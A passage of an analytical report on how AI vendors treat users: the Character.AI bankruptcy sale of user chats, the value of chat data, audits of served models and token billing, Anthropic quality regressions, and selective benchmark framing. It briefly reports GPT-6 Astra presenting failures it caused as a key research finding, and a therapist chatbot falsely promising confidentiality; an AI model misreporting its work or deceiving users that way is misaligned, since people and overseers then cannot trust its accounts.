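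Deleting a stored chat also doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already been trained on it. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that models may retain personal information from their training data, which people can sometimes recover. Opting out after two years of conversations therefore protects future conversations much better than earlier ones.

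### What users' data is worth

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, argue that the people who produce data lose their economic stake in it at each step, as companies turn the data into models and the models into products. They call this the "economic data processing inequality". The name borrows from a theorem in information theory. If someone computes Y from X, and then Z from Y alone, Z can't contain more information about X than Y does:

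I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The economic version is only an analogy, because a company could pay contributors more at a later step, whereas processing cannot restore lost information.

Jia and colleagues think three problems cause the loss. First, records of where data came from disappear as people copy it. They cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70 percent lacked licence information. Second, contributors have little bargaining power, because a platform sells everyone's work together under terms they accepted long ago. Reddit earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who had written the posts. Third, buyers usually pay a fixed sum, such as roughly $250 million over five years to News Corp, which doesn't rise if the data turns out to be more valuable. Each problem makes the others worse, since people who can't prove that a model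 used their work can't demand a share of the revenue.

The evidence comes from 73 public data deals. Only 16 disclosed an amount, for a total of $677.3 million. Six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and only one of those disclosed a sum, which was $2,500. Jia and colleagues conclude that documented royalties round to zero, though the sums paid under the other five deals have not been made public. Many of the deals involved news publishers, which pay their journalists wages. Reddit's volunteers are much more like chatbot users in this respect.

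None of these deals covered chatbot conversations, and some parts of the argument fit such conversations better than others. Users have even less bargaining power, because the vendor collects their conversations directly and doesn't need to buy them. But the vendor can keep track of where the conversations came from. According to court filings that Jones describes, Character.AI, a chatbot company, told a prospective buyer that it had records of the sources of each model's training data and the consents that applied. Data is untraceable partly because companies choose not to track it, and they keep better records when a buyer wants to see them.

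A defender of the vendors can reply that one person's conversations are worth almost nothing, and that users receive a cheap or free service in return. The first claim is probably true. Suppose that training on the conversations of N users is worth k ln N to the vendor, where k is a constant, so that each new user adds less than the one before:

value added by the last user ≈ k / N

If the vendor paid every user that amount, it would pay out k in total and keep the rest. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so ln N is about 21 and users would receive roughly 5 percent of the value of their data. The formula is only an illustration, and k may be small, as Asoni and colleagues' doubts about learning from conversations suggest. But it shows how each person's data can be nearly worthless to a vendor even if everyone's data together is valuable. Users could demand more than 5 percent only if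 they bargained as a group.

The claim that users get cheap service in exchange for their data is half right. Free users do get a good deal, since one person's chats are probably worth much less to a vendor than AI is worth to even the typical user. But subscribers pay $20 a month, and vendors still use their conversations by default. Users who opt out keep the same service at the same price, though OpenAI warns that it may suit their needs less well. So the service isn't really given in exchange for data, and vendors get the data mainly because most people don't change the setting.

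Data worth little to a vendor can be very sensitive for the person who provided it. A teenager's messages about self-harm might improve a model too little to measure, yet could do the teenager great damage if a stranger read them.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, including some that pose as therapists and doctors. Its assets included its users' conversations. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell those assets free of other parties' claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

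Character.AI users had reason to expect privacy. The company's policy stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Jones reports that when two consumer groups tested a therapist character, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me".

Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer of user chats in its bankruptcy sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a community news summary. A company can promise not to sell data separately and still reserve the right to pass it on with the business. A user who reads "we do not sell" is unlikely to think of bankruptcy, when this distinction matters most. OpenAI's consumer terms also let it transfer its rights to a successor, while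 users can't transfer theirs to anyone.

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, objected early. Those from 39 states and Washington, D.C. set nine conditions for handling users' data, and Character.AI's draft sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before. The bidder offered to pay $10 million and take on some liabilities, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, as reported by Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Character.AI later named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

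The signed contract contained promises from Character.AI about consent, age checks and minors, but they expired when the sale closed. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, adds that the contract required a court order that would have let the chats move without anyone's further consent and protected the buyer from claims over earlier conversations.

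By 24 November, 42 attorneys general from both parties had joined the opposition to Character.AI's asset sale. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). It included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. Duncan (2026) explains in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the buyer would have had no duty to delete data when users asked. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information.

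Smirks and Pangs won the Character.AI auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The cash part of the winning bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI now says no accounts or data of under-18 users will go to the buyer. It describes the deal as the sale of a working service rather than of data, and says the buyer is committed to its privacy standards. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

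Excluding minors' accounts is a real gain, and the attorneys general, who had asked for it a few days earlier, probably deserve much of the credit. But a 19-year-old's account may still contain what they wrote at 15, and some children presumably gave a false age when they signed up. The buyer also gets the AI models, and Character.AI has acknowledged that it trains models on users' conversations. The states had asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive chats. Jones notes that they cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy such models, including one in 2022 over data from children under 13.

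The winning bid comes to less than $2 for each adult American account, and that buys the brand, the apps and the models as well as the chats. Bankrupt companies sell cheaply, and lawsuits over children's deaths would put off many buyers, but the figure still supports the view that one person's data fetches very little. At that price, Character.AI would have given up little money per person by letting users decide.

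Many users would probably have agreed to the transfer. They want to keep their characters and chat histories, as GPT-4o's users did, and deleting everything to protect their privacy would have destroyed what they valued. Stronger limits on the buyer wouldn't necessarily have prevented a sale either. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, the winning bidders agreed to new limits on the use of customers' DNA data and still offered $305 million (Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025)). Character.AI could have emailed its adult users and moved only the accounts of those who said yes, but the contract it signed in November called for a court order that would make it unnecessary to ask them.

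## Information: what vendors know and users cannot check

Anyone can read a vendor's terms of service, however harsh, but most of what the vendor knows about its models stays inside the company. This information asymmetry is the second premise of the case against vendors.

A chatbot user may not know how the vendor made the model, which model is answering, or whether the answer is any good. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the others. A vendor could publish all its training data, then change the model a week later without telling users. Even a user who knew about the data and the change might not be able to tell whether a paragraph on tax law is correct.

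LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, sets out the terms economists use for such cases. Hidden information is what a buyer can't learn about a seller before they make a deal, such as what went into a model. Hidden action is what the buyer can't see the seller do afterwards, such as swapping the model for a cheaper one. Non-verifiability means that even a buyer who sees what the seller did can't prove it to a court or regulator. LaCroix applies the terms to people and the AI systems they delegate work to, but economists devised them for dealings between people, and they fit vendors and customers well.

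Users have even more trouble judging a chatbot's answers. People can judge a shirt before buying it and a restaurant meal after eating it. They often can't judge a car repair even afterwards, because a driver whose car runs well doesn't know whether it needed the new part. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called such products credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust. Some chatbot output is easy to check, like code that either runs or crashes. But a summary of a 200-page report is a credence good for anyone who uses it instead of reading the report.

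A dishonest AI vendor could cheat customers in the same ways as a dishonest mechanic. It could do too little by answering with a cheaper model than the customer chose, do too much by letting a model reason at length about an easy question, or charge for work it never did by overstating how much text it processed. Users can get a free second opinion from another company's model, but models trained on much of the same internet text may make the same mistake. The vendor often doesn't know whether a particular answer is right either, but unlike users, it can measure how often its models are wrong across a huge number of answers.

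### How vendors made their models

The most thorough measure of what vendors disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney both scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among seven mid-ranked companies, which averaged 36.

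Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models and how that use affects society. Ten of the 13 companies gave none of the key figures on energy, carbon emissions or water, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and design.

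Companies were more willing to publish test results, but outsiders often couldn't reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on the questions will get an inflated score.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the two averages aren't directly comparable. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and made several stricter, so a company could disclose the same information as before and still lose points. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, none of which scored above 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49.

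Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM.

The four vendors in the Index that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing information about the data, computing and other resources behind their models. Free users rarely ask for this information, but business customers probably demand it, since a bank's lawyers, for example, want to know where a model's training data came from before they approve it.

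But four companies are a small sample, and Amazon scored no better than the middle group. AI21 Labs and Amazon also scored among the lowest in 2023, so selling to businesses doesn't guarantee openness. Wan and colleagues note that scores depend heavily on how much effort a company puts into its report. A lesser-known company may also have more to gain from a high score than OpenAI does.

Releasing open-weight models doesn't make a company transparent either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all do so, yet they averaged 30. Someone who runs one of those models at home knows exactly which model is answering but very little about what went into it.

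### Which model is answering

People who use a model through a vendor's service don't even know that much. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders could link the model a vendor had tested to the model it was serving. The study covered nine vendors and seven hosts (companies that run other developers' models for a fee).

| What the vendor does | Vendors, out of nine |
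|---|---|
| Gives models dated or numbered names in its API | 9 |
| Publishes safety measurements | 7 |
| Allows outsiders to benchmark its models | 3 |
| Lists which exact version each general name refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders confirm that it serves the version it tested | 0 |

Anthropic was the partial exception. It named the version it tested, but some of its results on dangerous abilities came from other internal versions.

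A model can change a lot while its name stays the same. DeepSeek released ten successive versions under the name deepseek-chat over 19 months. It recorded the changes in public notes, so a careful developer could have followed them. Chatbot users get less information. Seven of the nine vendors also run a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed the exact version it was using. One person did all the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence.

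Vendors could tell users more than they do. The host Replicate identifies each model by a hash, a code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Another host, Together AI, states the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Lower precision saves money but can change the model's answers. Nobody can work out a file's contents from its hash, so a vendor could publish one even for a secret model. Customers would still have to trust the vendor to run the file that matches the hash.

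Researchers have also looked for ways to check a service from outside. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared a service's answers with those from an authentic copy of the model. They counted how often two answers to the same question had the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position, and used the average count as a measure of similarity:

distance = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

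If the service runs the same model, answers differ no more between the two sets than within each set, so the distance is about zero. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 questions, the test's median detection rate across various alterations was 77.4 percent. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published models. This doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because a misconfigured setting can have the same effect as deliberate cost-cutting.

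This method needs an authentic copy of the model, which people can download for Llama but not for GPT-4o or Claude. It also has trouble with a vendor that cheats only occasionally. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025), the test did no better than chance when a lower-precision version answered a fifth of requests. Programs that try to recognise a model by its writing style did no better at telling lower-precision versions from the originals. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye et al., 2025) uses questions that look like ordinary use to keep a dishonest vendor from spotting the audit and behaving well for it, but this method also needs an authentic copy.

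A customer without a copy of the model can still find out whether a service has changed. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some vendors let developers see these probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked them for a single token in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* and detected changes as small as one step of extra training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

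Many services hide the probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them. They look for short prompts on which the model is torn between two first tokens. How it chooses depends on the difference between the two tokens' internal scores and on the temperature, a setting that controls randomness:

probability of token A / probability of token B = e^(difference in scores / temperature)

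If two tokens have equal scores, the model picks each half the time. If an update makes their scores differ by 0.01, then at a temperature of 0.001 the odds become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, and the model picks the same token almost every time. An auditor therefore needs only a few one-token answers to detect a change this small.

The researchers monitored 53 inexpensive services in this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, Together AI's public notes confirmed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a quite different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year per service and would show that something had changed, but not whether the answers had got worse.

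The worst results come from unofficial resellers, which offer cheap access to well-known models or sell it in countries where the vendors don't operate. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 models sold by three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37 percent on a medical exam, compared with 84 percent for the real one. The results show how easily a seller can pass one model off as another, but they don't measure vendors' honesty, because vendors don't control these resellers.

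None of these researchers found a leading vendor secretly replacing its own model with a cheaper one. In September 2025, OpenAI did use a different model to answer some GPT-4o users, who noticed without a statistical test.

Users would probably need the vendor's help to be certain which model they are getting. Cai and colleagues see most promise in secure hardware, which can isolate a computation and certify which model ran it. In their trial with a small model, it reduced a busy server's output by less than 3 percent, though it slowed single requests more. Customers would then have to trust the chip maker instead of the vendor.

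### Bills for hidden reasoning

Developers usually pay by the token, and the vendor counts the tokens. The count is harder to check with reasoning models, because vendors charge for the model's reasoning but show customers only a summary of it, or none at all. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that solved a short problem about a ship. The bill listed 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning, so the customer could read about a ninth of the output they paid for.

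Even visible text leaves some room for cheating, because a model can write the same word in different ways. "Morocco" may be one token or three. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, devised an audit that keeps a running score, starting at 1:

new score = old score × (1 + λE)

E is the number of tokens the vendor reports minus the number the model would normally use for that text, and λ sets how much each answer counts. An honest vendor's reports are sometimes above the expected number and sometimes below it, so the score does not tend to grow. The auditor accuses the vendor if the score passes 20, which happens to an honest vendor at most 5 percent of the time. In experiments, the audit caught cheating within about 70 answers. But the auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which the vendor of a secret model would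 have to provide.

Hidden text is harder to audit. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that vendors file a coded fingerprint of the reasoning behind each answer. An auditor could then check a random sample to confirm that the text exists and is relevant to the question. The method caught up to 94.7 percent of inflated bills, but only 40.1 percent when a tenth of the tokens were fake. It works only if vendors take part.

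Wang and colleagues instead estimated the length of the reasoning from the question and the answer. In one test, about 64 percent of their estimates came within a third of the true length, which is far too rough to show that a particular bill is 10 percent too high. Errors partly cancel out over thousands of requests, so the method suits large customers better than small ones.

*Token Inflation* (2026) later showed that a dishonest vendor could defeat audits of this kind, because they rely on evidence the vendor itself supplies. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) extends the concern to services that charge for calls to other models or outside tools, which customers also can't see. All this research concerns possible overcharging. The researchers tested their audits on simulated cheating and don't report a real case.

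### Two drops in quality at Anthropic

In August and September 2025 many people complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and they were right. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that three separate bugs had sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice.

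At their worst, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's main models. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected much more than others. Anthropic reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that fixes were in place and on 17 September that a full explanation was available.

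Many users had suspected Anthropic of reducing model quality at busy times to save money. The company replied, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Users had no way to check this claim. It may well be true, since a company hiding such a practice would have had little reason to publish so much technical detail.

Claude Code got worse again in the spring of 2026, over nearly seven weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

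- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
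- On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users reported very different symptoms because the changes affected different people at different times. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble telling these complaints from the usual ones. Its own tests missed all three problems. It found the causes through users' reports, especially those with reproducible examples. Anthropic hasn't said what share of users the changes affected.

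LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses the company of having "silently degraded" the product. The accusation isn't quite fair to the 4 March change, which Anthropic announced inside the program. Most users kept the new default, so many may not have connected it with the worse results. The criticism fits the other two changes better, though Anthropic could hardly have announced a bug it didn't know about.

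Anthropic believes the bug also made usage limits run out faster than they should have, and on 23 April it reset the limits for all subscribers. That was decent compensation for people who still had a subscription, but those who had cancelled in frustration got nothing.

### How many trials it takes to notice

Anthropic had trouble separating real complaints from noise, and a single user is in a much worse position. Consider a programmer whose coding agent succeeds at 90 percent of tasks. If an update cuts that to 85 percent, she will see half as many failures again, but failures also come in runs by chance. To have an 80 percent probability of detecting the drop, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, she needs this many tasks with each version:

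n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 682

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent probability. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so she needs about 690 tasks before the update and 690 after it. At ten tasks a day, that would take 138 days, while the whole Claude Code episode lasted 47 days. Detecting a drop from 90 to 87 percent would take almost 1,800 tasks with each version.

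She would also have to know when the update happened, and her tasks would have to stay equally difficult. She could do better by saving a fixed set of tasks and rerunning them every week, but that takes time and uses up her allowance.

A vendor whose users run a million tasks a day collects 690 of them in about a minute. It knows exactly when it changed something, and it can give the new version to a random half of its users. But it can't always tell which tasks succeeded, because people often leave without saying whether the code worked. This helps explain how Anthropic missed the problem despite having so much data. One of its later tests showed that the instruction to be brief caused a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction at once.

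The same arithmetic explains why complaints are a poor guide to quality. If a million people ran the programmer's test on an unchanged model, about 25,000 would wrongly conclude that it had got worse. Some of them would post about it, and the rest would have nothing to post. Because complaints appear even when a model hasn't changed, a vendor can dismiss valid ones in good faith, as Anthropic nearly did.

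### What secrecy protects

Vendors have good reasons to keep some things secret. A rival could use a company's training details to catch up more cheaply. Sun and colleagues note that a rival could also train a copy on the model's hidden reasoning. Attackers could use a description of the safety filters to get around them. Disclosure also costs money, because someone has to prepare the reports and secure hardware slows the service a little.

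Vendor secrecy can also make audits harder. Cai and colleagues report that several vendors removed or restricted a feature after researchers showed that outsiders could use it to work out a model's full token probabilities. The vendors had a real interest in restricting it, but token probabilities are also among the best evidence an auditor can get.

Vendors also have a less respectable reason to say little about their training data, since the details might help people sue them. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. IBM shows that a company can disclose its training data in enough detail for outsiders to recreate it, and can also give auditors access. But IBM doesn't make one of the leading models, so its rivals have less to learn from its disclosures.

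None of these reasons applies to the facts that would have helped Claude Code's users most. A rival would gain almost nothing from learning that Anthropic had asked Claude for shorter answers on 16 April. Publishing a dated list of changes would also take little work, because engineers already need one to undo a change that goes wrong. The same is true of the exact version a vendor tested for safety, the version its chatbot is using today and the share of users a fault affected. Changes to safety filters are a harder case, but a vendor could give the date and leave out the details.

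Secrecy also can't justify stopping customers from measuring the product themselves. Six of the nine vendors that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read as forbidding it, usually because they ban using the service to build or support a competing product. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, earned the study's highest percentage score for disclosure, but its terms prohibit benchmarking. A customer who ran the programmer's test on Cohere's models might therefore be breaking the contract.

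## Framing: who says what the systems can do

Few customers will run 690 tasks to find out whether a model has got worse, so most rely on what other people say about it. The vendor usually speaks first. It writes the launch announcement, chooses which scores to include and decides who gets to try the model early.

Framing means shaping what people think a system is and can do, and whom they blame when it fails. It can work even when every statement is true. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. Of those told that one programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent of those told that 400 people would die under the same programme.

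A vendor can frame its product misleadingly without saying anything false. Anyone who learns the facts can expose a lie, but a vendor that has only framed its product may have nothing to retract. If a carmaker measures fuel consumption on a smooth, flat track, the published figure is accurate, but a driver who lives in the mountains will run out of petrol sooner than it suggests.

Critics say AI vendors frame their products mainly by choosing names for failures, forecasting a future in which everyone uses AI, and choosing tests.

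### Names for failure

When a chatbot invents a court case, most people say that it "hallucinated". The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater objected to the word in 2024. Someone who hallucinates usually perceives the world correctly, and the hallucination is a lapse. A language model produces likely text by the same process whether the text is true or false, so it is working normally when it invents a case. The word also makes the error sound like a symptom, which people don't usually blame on a manufacturer.

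Hicks and his colleagues argued from the meaning of the word and did not measure its effect on readers. Vendors can also use it while accepting responsibility. In 2025 Adam Kalai and other researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech traced hallucinations partly to the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model always does better by guessing. They suggested taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, then:

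expected score for guessing = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p exceeds t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75 percent.

Blame can also shift to the user. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the machines that had confused them.

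Chatbot users face a milder version when someone tells them that they wrote a bad prompt. Sometimes that is true, but the vendor decides how much skill its product requires. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Sam Altman conceded when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with". He added that their abilities were extraordinary "even if it takes a little extra work", but users will do most of that work.

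Companies don't always succeed in shifting the blame. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800.

### Forecasts of a future nobody can avoid

A forecast can come true partly because people act on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers planned their research to keep up with his prediction, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough managers believe that every firm will soon run on AI, they will buy it for fear of falling behind, as some already do.

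In a 2022 study, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found this kind of language in the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, which left citizens to discuss how to adopt it rather than whether to. Vendors are therefore not the only source of the idea.

Vendors also announce when their own forecasts have come true. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist considered Astra that intern, and that the company's president said artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that the company had published no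 result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work.

### Choosing the test and the score

Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that AI researchers treat a few benchmarks as measures of general ability, although each covers a narrow set of tasks. Their main examples were ImageNet, which tests object recognition in photographs, and GLUE, which tests language.

A company can also choose among several results from one test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before it launched Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. If 27 equally good versions get scores that differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Forlini (2026) recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some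 of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" Llama 4's results.

Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The first copies gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent. The version most people saw that afternoon gave 2 percent, and OpenAI later changed it back to 4.2. The maths score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI said most results vary by a few percentage points and that it had been correcting the numbers. Some of its changes raised Anthropic's scores, which makes it less likely that OpenAI planned to mislead.

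Readers could not tell whether the change from 4.2 to 2 percent was more than chance. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. With 500 questions, chance alone could move a rate of 4.2 percent by almost two points either way, while with 50,000 it would move the rate by less than 0.2 points.

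Testers also choose how to score refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 93.18 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, which put it in second place. In that run, another Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56 percent and the model dropped to 94th.

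### A perfect score with the right software

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model receives a grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves at each turn, and has to work out the rules and the goal. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more moves than the human baseline.

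The model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game and stores its notes. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, describes the two harnesses it uses. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

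Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapter and 70.3 percent with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without.

Both of Astra's scores are accurate, and the higher one may be more relevant to some customers because people use a whole product rather than a bare model. MindStudio argues that testing with the adapter is fair if the product people buy also preserves the model's reasoning between steps.

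The comparison with older models is harder to defend. In September OpenAI's launch chart compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with older models' results from less favourable conditions. Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the predecessor's 7.8 percent came from the standard harness. Her own publication had repeated the comparison. GPT-6 Astra still made real progress, scoring 62.7 percent on the standard harness, eight times its predecessor's score.

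Much of the remaining gap came from software. Zeng and colleagues wrote their own harness for the same predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and raised its score on the public games from 13 to 95 percent. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result, but a second attempt can't explain most of an 82-point gain.

None of these scores shows how well a model handles an ordinary request. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants. His impression comes from posts and his own use rather than a survey. However, the Brazilian site TecStudio also reported users' complaints alongside the model's perfect ARC-AGI-3 score in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

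### Doing a researcher's job

OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol as "a new standard for professional work", with outputs that "match industry standards" (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested Astra and five other models on work its own staff do. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

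A score of 65 percent means the work met 65 percent of the requirements on the graders' list. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models also averaged 65 percent in an earlier round, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its test runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

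This is good evidence against handing a whole job to a model, but weaker evidence that the models aren't very useful. A draft that meets 82 percent of the requirements could save someone hours, and managers send back human drafts too. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), all from one employer. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If testers remove each task that models master, models will always fail the tasks that remain.

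### Right once or right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and gave every question to each model six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

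| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
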